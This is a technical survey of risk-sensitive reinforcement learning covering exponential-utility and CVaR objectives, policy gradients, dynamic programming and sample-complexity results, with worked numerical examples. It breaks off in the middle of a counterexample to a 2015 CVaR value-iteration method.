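# Risk-sensitive and CVaR reinforcement learning: optimizing beyond expected return

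## What expected return leaves out, and Howard and Matheson's exponential utility of 1972

Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning takes into account how much an agent's results vary, and especially how bad the bad ones are. In reinforcement learning a program, the agent, learns by trial and error: it acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior, normally to increase its average reward. A good average can hide a rare catastrophe, which matters more for a surgical robot or a pension fund than for a program that plays millions of games of chess, where one loss is harmless. Most work on the problem changes the quantity that the agent maximizes. Two replacements for the average have drawn most of the attention: exponential utility, which dates from 1972, and conditional value-at-risk.

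The usual setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action. It then collects a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions, and a stationary policy uses the same rule at every step. The return is the total reward of one run, often discounted by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t for some γ below 1. Because the transitions are random, each policy has a distribution of returns. A risk-neutral agent compares policies only by the means of those distributions.

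### A gamble against a sure thing

Suppose policy A returns 100 with probability 0.95 and −500 with probability 0.05, while policy B always returns 60. A's mean return is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 500 = 70, so a risk-neutral agent chooses A and loses 500 in one run out of twenty on average.

One alternative is value-at-risk (VaR), the return at the boundary of the worst fraction α of outcomes. With α = 0.1, the worst tenth of A's runs consists of the 5% that end in disaster and another 5% that return an ordinary 100, so A's VaR is 100. An agent that maximizes VaR also chooses A, and would do so even if the loss were 500 million, because VaR doesn't depend on how far returns fall below the boundary.

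Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 0.1, the CVaR of A is (0.05 × −500 + 0.05 × 100) / 0.1 = −200, against 60 for B, so an agent that maximizes CVaR chooses B. Lowering α makes the agent more risk-averse. The CVaR of A equals its mean, 70, at α = 1 and is below 60 when α is less than 0.75.

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) defines a risk measure as coherent if it meets four conditions: a position that never pays less than another is no riskier, adding a sure gain lowers the risk by exactly that amount, doubling a position doubles its risk, and the risk of two positions together is at most the sum of their separate risks. VaR fails the last condition. At α = 0.06, one run of A has a VaR of 100, but two independent runs together have a VaR of −400, which is a worse return than the sum of 200.

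Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that rewriting the reward function and maximizing the mean as usual cannot, in general, reproduce risk aversion. In their example, a cautious agent takes a sure 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing. For the standard risk-averse utilities, including the exponential, no reward that depends only on the current state and action has a mean that ranks all policies the way the utility of the original return does. If the designer only needs one particular stationary, deterministic policy to rank first, rather than the whole ranking to match, a suitable reward always exists. Skalse and Abate argue for matching the whole ranking because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the objective must also order the imperfect ones correctly.

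### The certain equivalent

The first to build an aversion to risk into the objective of an MDP were Ronald Howard of Stanford University and James Matheson of the Stanford Research Institute. Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, looked for the policy with the highest certain equivalent, the sure amount that an agent values exactly as much as a gamble. They scored a return Z by the exponential utility −exp(−βZ), where β above 0 sets the strength of the aversion. Averaging this score over the possible returns and converting the average back into units of reward gives

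CE(Z) = −(1/β) ln E[exp(−βZ)].

As β approaches 0, the certain equivalent approaches the mean. When β is negative and the sign of the utility is flipped, the agent seeks risk, which has been useful in training language models. The sign convention varies, and many recent papers use a negative β for a risk-averse agent.

For small β, a series expansion gives a more familiar expression, the mean minus (β/2) times the variance. Policy A has a variance of 17,100, so the two expressions can be compared.

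| β | Certain equivalent of A | Mean minus (β/2) × variance | Choice by certain equivalent (B = 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 65.3 | 65.7 | A |
| 0.001 | 59.7 | 61.5 | B, narrowly |
| 0.01 | −205 | −15.5 | B |

At β = 0.001 the approximation is off by less than two units, which is enough to reverse the choice. At β = 0.01 it is useless. The exact formula depends on every moment of the distribution, and a rare large loss mainly affects the higher moments. The disaster has a probability of 0.05, but at β = 0.01 it contributes about 95% of E[exp(−βZ)].

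Howard and Matheson chose the exponential because they required what they called the delta property: if every prize in a lottery rises by the same amount Δ, the certain equivalent must rise by Δ too. Exponential utility has this property because E[exp(−β(Z + Δ))] = exp(−βΔ) · E[exp(−βZ)], and the logarithm in the certain equivalent turns the extra factor back into an added Δ. Among smooth increasing utilities u, only the linear and the exponential qualify, because the delta property forces the agent's local risk aversion, which economists measure by −u″/u′, to be the same at every level of wealth. Solving −u″/u′ = β for constant β gives a straight line when β = 0 and an exponential otherwise.

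With exponential utility, an agent can plan without keeping track of what it has already earned. If it has collected x so far, the utility of its total reward is −exp(−βx) · exp(−β × future reward). The factor exp(−βx) is positive and the same for every option, so it cannot change their order. An agent with logarithmic utility, by contrast, might take a gamble when rich that it would refuse when poor. Planning for such an agent requires adding the reward so far to the state, which is how Bäuerle and Rieder (2014) solved problems with general utilities in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*. Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the expected return does not avoid the difficulty either. In *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) showed that policies that randomize or use the history can then do better than policies that do neither.

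*Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) later arrived at the same utilities by studying computation. It showed that, for an undiscounted return, only linear and exponential expected utilities obey a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state in terms of the values of the states after it. Tracking the entire distribution of returns, as some modern algorithms do, does not increase the number of objectives that an agent can optimize exactly.

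### Solving the problem backwards

Dynamic programming solves a sequential problem from the end, one step at a time. Let u(i, n) be the best expected utility for an agent in state i with n steps left. Let p(j | i, a) be the probability that action a leads from i to j, and r(i, a, j) the reward on the way. With no steps left and nothing more to collect, u(i, 0) = −1. Then, for β above 0,

u(i, n+1) = max over a of Σ_j p(j | i, a) · exp(−β r(i, a, j)) · u(j, n).

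In the risk-neutral version the agent adds the reward to the value of the next state. Here it multiplies by the exponential of the reward. The certain equivalent of being in state i is −(1/β) ln(−u(i, n)), and in those units the recursion reads

V(i, n+1) = max over a of −(1/β) ln Σ_j p(j | i, a) · exp(−β [r(i, a, j) + V(j, n)]).

With exponential utility, the best action depends only on the current state and the number of steps left, and finding it takes about as much computation as in the risk-neutral case. The method also extends to continuous states and actions. Chapman and Smith (2021) proved in *Classical Risk-Averse Control for a Finite-Horizon Borel Model* that, under continuity conditions, an optimal policy exists in this setting without the need to enlarge the state.

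For a process that runs forever without discounting, the total reward has no limit, and Howard and Matheson maximized its growth per step instead. *[Paper Note] Risk-sensitive Markov decision processes* (2024), a reader's summary of their article, lays out the argument. Fix a stationary policy and form the matrix Q with entries Q(i, j) = p(i, j) · exp(−β r(i, j)). Each additional step multiplies the vector of utilities by Q once more. If every state can eventually reach every other and the process does not cycle, the largest eigenvalue λ of Q comes to dominate, and each further step multiplies the utilities by about λ. The certain equivalent therefore grows by

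g = −(1/β) ln λ

per step. Howard and Matheson called g the certain equivalent gain.

Two machines with the same long-run average can have very different values of g. Each machine earns 1 in each step it works and 0 in each step it is broken. The first breaks down with probability 0.1 per step, and each step of repair succeeds with probability 0.5. For the second, these probabilities are 0.02 and 0.1. Both machines work five-sixths of the time, so both earn 0.83 per step on average. At β = 1, their largest eigenvalues are 0.575 and 0.901, which give values of g of 0.55 and 0.10. The second machine breaks down less often, but its breakdowns last ten steps on average instead of two, and these longer breakdowns make its total earnings far more variable.

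To find the best stationary policy, Howard and Matheson used policy iteration, which alternates two operations. The first evaluates the current policy by solving, for all states i at once,

exp(−β [g + v(i)]) = Σ_j p(i, j) · exp(−β [r(i, j) + v(j)]),

where v(i) measures the advantage of starting in state i and the analyst sets v to 0 in one reference state. The unknowns are g and the remaining v's, as many as there are equations. The second operation improves the policy: in each state it selects the action with the highest value of −(1/β) ln Σ_j p(j | i, a) · exp(−β [r(i, a, j) + v(j)]). The procedure stops when no state changes its action.

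### A worst case with a price on it

The certain equivalent has a second interpretation, in which the agent is unsure of its own model. For β above 0,

CE(Z) = min over Q of { E_Q[Z] + (1/β) · KL(Q ‖ P) },

where P is now the distribution of returns that the model predicts, Q is any alternative distribution, and KL is the relative entropy, a measure of how far Q departs from P. An imaginary adversary picks the distribution that hurts the agent most, but pays for every departure from the model. A larger β makes departures cheaper. For policy A at β = 0.001, the adversary's best move is to raise the chance of disaster from 5% to about 8.8%. That lowers the mean to 47.5, the penalty adds back 12.2, and the sum is the 59.7 of the table. At β = 0.01 the adversary raises the chance to about 95.5%.

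Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, describe a general version of this formula that allows penalties other than relative entropy and so covers more criteria. One of these is CVaR, which has its own worst-case interpretation. The same idea links exponential utility to H-infinity control, an engineering method for designing controllers that withstand the worst disturbance. Biswas and Borkar (2023), in *Ergodic Risk-sensitive control*, list this link and uses in mathematical finance among the reasons the 1972 article attracted four decades of further work.

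The interpretation also helps a designer choose β, which otherwise has no obvious meaning. The designer can ask how wrong the model might plausibly be, and whether to guard against a disaster probability of 8.8% or 95.5%.

### Units, discounting and data

β can be interpreted only relative to the units of reward. At β = 0.0005, an agent prefers A to B because their certain equivalents are 65.3 and 60. If an engineer multiplies all rewards by ten without changing β, the certain equivalent of A becomes about −340 and that of B becomes 600. Rescaling would not change a choice based on the mean or on CVaR at a fixed α. Because doubling a position does not always double its certain equivalent, exponential utility also does not yield a coherent measure of risk.

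Discounting causes a subtler problem, because it makes the agent's caution fade with time. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by βγ^t in the exponent, so the agent evaluates it as if its risk parameter were βγ^t instead of β. Suppose the agent chooses between A and B in every period, with β = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, and prefers B until the effective parameter falls below about 0.00098. The best plan is then to play B for 23 periods and A ever after, although the situation never changes. Jaquette (1976) proved in *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* that with exponential utility over an infinite horizon, an optimal policy exists but need not be stationary.

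Planners can handle this by computing a value for each combination of state and current risk parameter. The value at β then depends on values at βγ, which depend on values at βγ², and so on. Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026) turned this chain into algorithms with explicit stopping rules in *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*. A formula sets a number of periods N based on the error tolerance, and the planner computes actions for only the first N periods. Discounting shrinks later outcomes so much that the agent can follow any rule after period N and stay within the tolerance. N grows only with the logarithm of the inverse tolerance, so making the tolerance ten times smaller adds a fixed number of periods.

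Another way out is to change the objective and apply the certain equivalent afresh at every step:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) − (γ/β) ln E[exp(−β V(s′))] },

with s′ the next state. Without discounting this agrees with the original objective. With discounting it does not, because β no longer shrinks. In exchange the problem again has a stationary optimal policy, as Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, note. The price is that V is no longer the certain equivalent of the total discounted return, which is what a user would usually want to know.

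All of these methods assume that the planner knows the transition probabilities. An agent that has to learn them from experience faces a harder obstacle. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, studied regret, the total shortfall in certain equivalent against the best policy, summed over all the episodes of learning. For episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, they proved that on the hardest problems the regret of every algorithm after T steps in total is at least of the order

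(exp(|β|H/2) − 1) / |β| × √(T log T).

In the risk-neutral case, the dependence on H is only polynomial. The logarithm in the certain equivalent already returns the objective to the scale of the rewards, so the exponential dependence is not an artifact of the utility function.

The hard cases constructed in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (Essakine and Vernade, 2026) show the reason. A normal run returns about H, a failed run returns about 0, and failures have probability exp(−βH). A normal run contributes exp(−βH) to the expectation inside the certain equivalent. A failed run contributes 1, which is also exp(−βH) after weighting by its probability. Failures therefore count as much as all the normal runs together, but the agent needs on the order of exp(βH) episodes to see one.

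The algorithms of 2020 needed far more data than this lower bound requires, and later work has closed most of the gap. *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) removed a factor of exp(|β|H²) from the guarantees. Essakine and Vernade then gave an algorithm whose data requirement matches their lower bound up to logarithmic factors when the error tolerance is small. The exponent is |β| times the largest possible return in an episode. For the step-by-step objective with discounting, Bahrami and colleagues reduced the factor from exp(2|β|/(1 − γ)) to exp(|β|/(1 − γ)), which matches the exponent of the known lower bound. With γ = 0.99 and β = 0.1, the factor falls from about 485 million to about 22,000. No algorithm can remove the remaining exponential in the worst case, but it is smaller when the designer asks for less caution.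 With the same γ and β = 0.01, the factor is below 3.

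## Learning a CVaR policy from sampled runs: the policy gradients of 2014

CVaR averages the worst fraction α of runs, and a change of policy alters both the returns of those runs and which runs count as the worst. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a formula that makes this manageable. It replaces the set of worst runs by a single number, the threshold ν:

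CVaR(Z) = max over ν of { ν − (1/α) E[(ν − Z)⁺] }.

Here (x)⁺ is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, so (ν − Z)⁺ is the shortfall, the amount by which the return Z falls below the threshold ν.

Policy A returns 100 with probability 0.95 and −500 otherwise. With α = 0.1, the expression in braces is 0 − 10 × 0.05 × 500 = −250 at ν = 0, 100 − 10 × 0.05 × 600 = −200 at ν = 100, and −1,100 at ν = 200. The maximum, −200, is A's CVaR, and the threshold that attains it, 100, is A's VaR. In general, raising ν by one unit adds 1 and subtracts P(Z < ν)/α, so the expression increases until a fraction α of the runs lies below the threshold.

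For a fixed ν, the expression is an ordinary expected value, and an agent can improve it with the tools it would use for the mean. Policy gradient methods give the policy adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and estimate from sampled runs how the objective responds to them. They rely on the identity ∇E[f(run)] = E[f(run) · ∇log P(run)], where P(run) is the probability of the run under the current policy. Putting the shortfall in place of f gives

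∇CVaR = (1/α) E[∇log P(run) · (Z − ν) · 1{Z ≤ ν}],

with ν equal to the current policy's VaR. The last factor is 1 when the return is at or below ν and 0 otherwise. The threshold also moves when the policy changes, but at the maximum a small change in ν has no first-order effect, so the formula can ignore it. The agent doesn't need to know the transition probabilities either, because they don't depend on θ and drop out of ∇log P(run).

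The agent learns only from its worst runs, because runs above the threshold contribute nothing to the update. Inside the tail, Z − ν is negative or zero, so the update makes the actions of a bad run less likely, in proportion to how far the run fell below the threshold.

Suppose an agent picks A with probability p and otherwise picks policy B, which always returns 60. At p = 0.5 the threshold is 60, and only the disasters, 2.5% of all runs, lie below it. The gradient with respect to p is 10 × 0.025 × (−560) × (1/0.5) = −280. Raising p by one percentage point therefore lowers the CVaR by 2.8, although it raises the mean by 0.1.

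### Maximizing the mean under a limit on the tail

Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, kept the mean as the objective and added a limit on the tail. In terms of rewards, their agent maximizes E[Z] subject to CVaR(Z) ≥ b. They turned the limit into a penalty with a multiplier λ ≥ 0:

L(θ, ν, λ) = E[Z] + λ · ( ν − (1/α) E[(ν − Z)⁺] − b ).

The agent looks for a point where neither a change in θ and ν can raise L nor a change in λ can lower it. In each iteration it simulates a batch of runs with the current policy and makes three updates:

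- **Threshold.** ν goes up if less than a fraction α of the runs ended at or below it, and down if more did.
- **Policy.** θ moves along the gradient of the mean plus λ times the CVaR gradient.
- **Multiplier.** λ goes up if the estimated CVaR is below b, and down if it is above.

All step sizes shrink over time, slowest for ν and fastest for λ. In the long run, ν therefore settles at the VaR of the current policy before the policy has moved much, and the policy settles before λ has moved much. The convergence proof needs this separation, but it can take a while to appear. In Chow and Ghavamzadeh's experiment, the step sizes at iteration i were 0.01/i^0.55 for ν and 0.05/i^0.8 for the policy, so ν had the larger step size only after iteration 625 of 1,000.

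The proof guarantees only a local optimum, and the mixture of A and B shows why. As p rises from 0, the CVaR falls along 60 − 280p until p reaches about 0.947, then rises along 100p − 300. An agent that almost always plays A has a threshold of 100, so a safe return of 60 counts as one of its bad outcomes. If it starts at p = 0.96, the gradient leads it to play A all the time, with a CVaR of −200, when playing B all the time would give 60. A larger λ would not help, because near p = 1 the penalty also favors A. Prashanth (2018) also settles for local optima in *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs*, first published in 2014, noting that a global optimum is intractable even with variance as the measure of risk.

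### Adding the running total to the state

Estimates based on whole runs are noisy, especially when the runs are long. Chow and Ghavamzadeh therefore also developed actor-critic algorithms, which update the policy after every step using a critic, a learned estimate of each state's value. For CVaR, the state must also include how much more reward the agent needs to reach its threshold, because the best action can depend on it. Suppose the last decision of a run is between a sure 10 and an even chance of 40 or nothing. An agent that needs 10 more should take the sure 10, which leaves no shortfall. An agent that needs 40 more should gamble, because that lowers its expected shortfall from 30 to 20.

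Bäuerle and Ott (2011) had shown in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* that some optimal policy depends only on the time, the current state and the reward so far. Chow and Ghavamzadeh added a number x to the state, which starts at ν and becomes (x − r)/γ after a reward r. It measures how much more reward the agent needs to reach the threshold. At the end of the run, the agent receives a penalty of (λ/α) · (x)⁺. With x in the state, the objective is again a sum of rewards, so a critic can learn its value in the usual way. The critic updates faster than ν, the policy and λ.

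The test was an optimal-stopping problem. A buyer sees a price that starts at 1 and at each step either accepts it or pays 0.1 to wait. If the buyer waits, the price rises by 50% with probability 0.65 and otherwise falls by 20%. The buyer must accept by step 20. The discount factor was 0.95 and α was 0.1. The limits on the CVaR of the cost were 1.9 for the policy gradient and 2.5 for the actor-critic algorithms. The table gives averages over 1,000 test runs. These are costs, so lower is better.

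| Algorithm | Mean cost | Variance | CVaR of cost | Runs at or above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, mean only | 0.88 | 0.26 | 2.09 | 5.8% |
| Policy gradient with CVaR limit | 1.11 | 0.11 | 1.76 | 1.2% |
| Actor-critic, mean only | 1.20 | 0.64 | 2.65 | 2.9% |
| Actor-critic with CVaR limit, all updates at every step | 1.20 | 0.29 | 2.39 | 3.1% |
| Actor-critic with CVaR limit, ν and λ updated after each run | 1.22 | 0.37 | 2.39 | 2.6% |

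With the policy gradient, the limit cut the CVaR of the cost by 16% and raised the mean by 27%. With the actor-critic algorithms, it cut the CVaR by 10% and barely raised the mean. However, these results do not fit the published settings. A buyer who accepts the first price always pays exactly 1, which is lower than both the mean and the CVaR of the cautious policies. The discounted price also rises by 19% per step on average, so no policy should have a mean cost below 1, yet the mean in the first row is 0.88. The penalty evidently moved costs in the intended direction, but the sizes of the effects deserve little weight.

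### Taking the threshold from the batch

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, maximized CVaR itself without learning the threshold ν separately. Their algorithm sorts the N returns of a batch, takes the return at position αN (rounded up) as ν, and inserts it into the gradient formula, so it needs only one learning rate. The gradient estimate is biased, however, because the sample quantile is a biased estimate of the true quantile. The bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, and the policy converges to a local optimum if the batch size slowly grows.

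Subtracting ν accounts for the runs that move into or out of the tail when the policy changes. Tamar and colleagues showed that applying an ordinary policy gradient to the worst runs without this subtraction can produce an arbitrarily large error.

They tested the method on the video game Tetris, with 1, 4, 8 and 16 points for clearing one to four lines at once, so waiting for a big clearance could earn more points but was risky. Training started from a policy already improved by an ordinary policy gradient. With α = 0.05 and 1,000 games per batch, the agent reached a higher CVaR but a lower average score. The largest change in its parameters discouraged deep wells, which are narrow gaps that can earn many points when filled but make the stack higher. The policy depended only on the board and not on the score so far, so the best policy of this kind may fall short of the optimum.

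### Twenty useful runs out of 400

At α = 0.05, only the worst 20 runs in a batch of 400 contribute to the gradient. One remedy is importance sampling, which samples bad runs more often and gives each of them less weight. Tamar and colleagues' algorithm converged more than twice as fast with importance sampling in Tetris, where α = 0.01 and batches of 200 games left only two games in the tail. Standard importance sampling requires the transition probabilities, which a learning agent doesn't have, so Prashanth proposed a heuristic that uses only the policy's action probabilities.

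Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed instead that the designer controls some of the training conditions, such as the traffic in a driving simulator. After each batch, their sampler shifts these conditions toward those of the worst runs. It still draws a fifth of the runs from the original distribution, in case other conditions become the dangerous ones as the agent improves. They proved that sampling exactly from the tail would reduce the variance of the gradient by a factor of at least 1/α, enough to make up for the discarded runs, though real samplers achieve only part of this reduction.

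A second problem, which Greenberg and colleagues called blindness to success, persists even with more data. In their maze, the agent loses one point per step, up to 32, and gains 16 for reaching the goal. The short path crosses a zone where, with probability 0.2, a guard takes a random number of points, 32 on average. The long path is safe and has the best CVaR at α = 0.05. During training with the standard CVaR gradient, the agent took the long path in up to half of the runs in a batch, but none of these runs was among the worst 5%. In most batches, the worst runs all returned −32 because they reached neither the guard nor the goal. The threshold ν was then also −32, so Z − ν was zero for every run in the tail and the gradient vanished.

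Once this has happened, the agent rarely escapes. If a quarter of all runs share the lowest return, α is 0.05 and each batch has 400 runs, the probability of escaping within a million updates is below one in ten million. Larger batches lower it further, because the share of lowest-return runs varies less from batch to batch. Tamar and colleagues had considered discrete rewards a minor technicality. Their Tetris agent had no trouble with them, but it started from a policy that could already play.

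Greenberg and colleagues start with α = 1, the ordinary mean, and gradually lower α over the first 80% of training. On its own, this schedule led the agent to the short path, which has the best mean. With the sampler alone, the agent still failed to learn from its successes. With both, it learned from its successes and also met the guard often enough to prefer the long path. In a driving game at α = 0.01, where the car ahead braked hard in about one run in 25, the combination lowered the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the baselines. The standard CVaR gradient did worse there than an ordinary policy gradient, even on CVaR. The method needs a simulator whose dangers the designer can adjust.

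### Using every run

Other remedies change the rewards instead of the sampling. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps all runs but replaces each return Z with min(Z, C) for some cap C. Because min(Z, C) = C − (C − Z)⁺, maximizing the mean capped return is the same as minimizing the expected shortfall below C. Mead and colleagues proved that if C is the VaR of the CVaR-optimal policy, any policy that maximizes the mean capped return also maximizes CVaR. In the choice between A and B, that cap is 60, so policy A is worth 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 500 = 32 and B is worth 60. The agent therefore moves toward B from any starting point.

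The agent doesn't know this cap in advance, so the algorithm lets C follow the VaR of the current policy. If C equals that VaR exactly, the capped gradient is on average α times the ordinary CVaR gradient. The earlier problem then returns, because at p = 0.96 the cap is 100, and A is worth 70 against 60 for B. Part of the benefit comes from a minimum value for C, which Mead and colleagues set slightly above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing, such as a gambler who always bets zero. Runs that fail completely then stay below the cap and better runs score higher than they do, so the gradient does not vanish. The algorithm also divides the capped return among the steps of a run, which makes it easier to tell which actions mattered. Mead and colleagues report that it consistently outperformed the CVaR gradients they compared it with.

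Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, addressed a weakness of the running-total state, which is that all the reward arrives at the end of the run. With discounting, the only bounded solution to the usual recursion for this state is a value of zero everywhere, which is useless. In their version, the reward for each step is the amount by which it reduces the remaining shortfall. If the threshold is 100 and the agent earns 30, 50 and 40, the shortfall goes from 100 to 70, 20 and 0, so the step rewards are 30, 50 and 20. Without discounting, return capping assigns the same step rewards for a cap of 100. But their algorithms, which learn values instead of following a policy gradient, cover a grid of thresholds rather than a single cap, and one training run yields policies for every α. They proved that the new recursion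 has the correct solution and bounded the error that the grid introduces. In their experiments, the algorithms learned policies that trade performance against safety.

Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, used the fact that CVaR is the average of VaR over all levels from 0 to α. VaR has a step-by-step recursion that lets an agent learn from every run, good or bad. Their algorithm mixes a gradient based on this recursion with the standard CVaR gradient. Both gradients optimize the same quantity, so mixing them leaves the objective unchanged, and the designer can phase out the VaR part late in training. Whether the VaR part converges from an arbitrary starting point remains open.

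Luo and Delage compared several methods on three tasks, with only 20 runs per update and ten random seeds:

- **Maze, α = 0.1.** The standard CVaR gradient failed because its tail was flat. Return capping, although it received the correct cap, found the safe path with some seeds and not others. Quantile gradients found it quickly and reliably.
- **Lunar lander, α = 0.2.** Landing on the right half of the ground added a large random reward with mean zero. Only with quantile gradients did the agent learn to land on the left nearly every time, and it also reached the highest CVaR.
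- **Inverted pendulum, α = 0.2.** Return capping earned high returns but did not consistently avoid a region with noisy rewards. The standard CVaR gradient avoided it but learned slowly. Quantile gradients did well on both counts.

Small batches put the standard gradient at a disadvantage, because it had two to four useful runs per update in these tests. The comparison also left out Greenberg and colleagues' method, which requires control over the environment.

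### How the need for data grows as α shrinks

For small problems with finitely many states, Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, studied regret measured in CVaR over K episodes. With S states, A actions and returns between 0 and 1, they proved that any algorithm's expected regret on the hardest problems is at least of the order √(SAK/α). For their algorithm, which plans optimistically with the running-total state, they proved a matching upper bound, up to logarithmic factors, only for returns with a continuous distribution whose density is bounded away from zero. Without that condition, their upper bound was √(SAK)/α.

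*Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (Chen, August 2026) showed that the same algorithm achieves √(SAK/α) without the condition, apart from terms that grow more slowly with K. The proof relies on bounding the variance of the shortfall. A threshold of 0 always gives an estimated CVaR of 0, so the algorithm picks another threshold only if that threshold's estimated mean shortfall is at most α. Because the shortfall lies between 0 and 1, its variance is no larger than its mean, so the variance is at most α plus an estimation error that shrinks with experience.

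To bring the average regret per episode down to ε, the agent needs on the order of SA/(αε²) episodes. At α = 0.05 that is 20 times as many as at α = 1, in line with the 20 useful runs out of 400. Under the older guarantee, it would have been 400 times as many. CVaR also avoids the exponential amount of data that exponential utility requires in the worst case, because an event of probability q can lower CVaR by at most q/α times the range of returns. The agent can therefore miss events much rarer than α with little effect on its CVaR.

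The new bound is of little use for short training runs. The slower-growing terms in Chen's bound still scale with 1/α, and they become negligible only when the number of episodes K is well above S²A²H⁴/α², where H is the number of steps per episode. For 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and α = 0.05, this threshold is 6.4 billion episodes.

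## Planning for CVaR by value iteration: the 2015 method and its refutation

The CVaR policy gradients of 2014 can get stuck in a local optimum. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, published a dynamic programming method that was supposed to find the global optimum when the transition probabilities are known. Other researchers built on it for eight years. Then Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, showed that the method can produce the wrong value and the wrong policy, no matter how precise the computation.

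### An adversary with a limited budget

The method starts from a worst-case interpretation of CVaR. As with exponential utility, an imaginary adversary distorts the model's probabilities, but here distortions are free and none may make an outcome more than 1/α times as likely:

CVaR(Z) = min over ξ of E[ξ · Z], with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1.

Here ξ is the factor by which the adversary multiplies the probability of each outcome. For policy A at α = 0.1, the adversary can raise the chance of disaster from 5% to 50%, which lowers the mean to A's CVaR of −200.

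Chow and colleagues extended this to runs of many steps. At every step, their adversary multiplies the transition probabilities by factors whose product along any run may be at most 1/α. The lowest mean return that the adversary can cause is then exactly the CVaR of the return. This holds because the probability of a run is the product of its transition probabilities, so the factors for single steps multiply to one factor for the whole run. Conversely, any permitted factors for whole runs can be split into factors for single steps, as long as the adversary's choices may depend on the run's history.

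At α = 0.1, the adversary can make one transition ten times as likely, or two transitions about three times as likely each, but it cannot make the worst happen at every step. If a policy has a CVaR of 50 at α = 0.1, its mean return is at least 50 under every model that makes no run more than ten times as likely as the designer's model does. The guarantee does not cover events that the designer's model rules out, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero.

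### A recursion over risk levels

To plan backwards, the algorithm has to know how much of the budget is left. Chow and colleagues therefore added a risk level y to the state. It starts at α, and the remaining budget is 1/y. If the adversary multiplies the probability of moving to state s′ by ξ(s′), the level there becomes y · ξ(s′). In terms of rewards, the recursion is

V(s, y) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · min over ξ of Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) · ξ(s′) · V(s′, y ξ(s′)) },

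where each ξ(s′) lies between 0 and 1/y and the distorted probabilities add up to 1. The new levels then average to y, so the adversary in effect divides the current level among the next states. The level at s′ is the fraction of the runs through s′ that count among the worst. At level 1 they all count, and the agent maximizes the ordinary mean from there on.

Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler had already proved a recursion of this kind for a fixed policy. Chow and colleagues added the maximum over actions.

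Because y can take any value between 0 and 1, the algorithm computes V only on a grid of levels and interpolates between them. It interpolates y · V rather than V, since y times the CVaR at level y is piecewise linear in y when there are finitely many possible returns. That function is also convex, so the adversary's problem becomes a linear program. Each sweep over the states multiplies the distance to the recursion's solution by at most γ. If neighboring grid levels differ by a factor θ, the claimed error was on the order of (θ − 1)/(1 − γ), plus a small tolerance for levels near zero. One run was supposed to give the optimal policy for every α and starting state.

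### Robots on a misdrawn map

Chow and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated vehicle that crosses a grid of 64 by 53 cells, with 80 obstacles and 3,312 states. Each move costs 1, and with probability 0.05 the vehicle moves to a random neighboring cell. Hitting an obstacle costs 40 and ends the run. The discount factor was 0.95, the algorithm used 21 risk levels, and the computation took about two hours.

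They computed one policy with α = 1 and another with α = 0.11, both on the original map. To imitate errors in the map, they then generated 20 maps by shifting each obstacle to a neighboring cell with probability 0.5, and ran each policy 20 times on each map.

| Policy | Failed runs out of 400 | Average cost of successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral (α = 1) | over 120 | 18.137 |
| Risk-averse (α = 0.11) | 5 | 18.878 |

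The risk-averse policy cut the failure rate from at least 30% to about 1% and raised the cost by 4%, which understates the length of the detour. The start and the goal are nearly 50 cells apart, so the costs must be discounted, and at a discount factor of 0.95 a 4% increase corresponds to about ten extra moves.

The cautious route probably did well because it kept farther from all obstacles. The equivalence with the adversary does not explain this result, because the adversary can only multiply the probabilities in the original map, and that map gave zero probability to collisions with an obstacle that moves into a free cell. The test also had no known optimum for comparison, so it could not show whether the algorithm had found the best policy.

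### A counterexample with two actions

Hau and colleagues refuted the method with an example that has only one decision. The agent starts in state s1 or s2 with equal probability, and α is 0.5. In s2 it receives 10 whatever it does. In s1 it chooses between a1, which gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6, and a2, which always gives 0.

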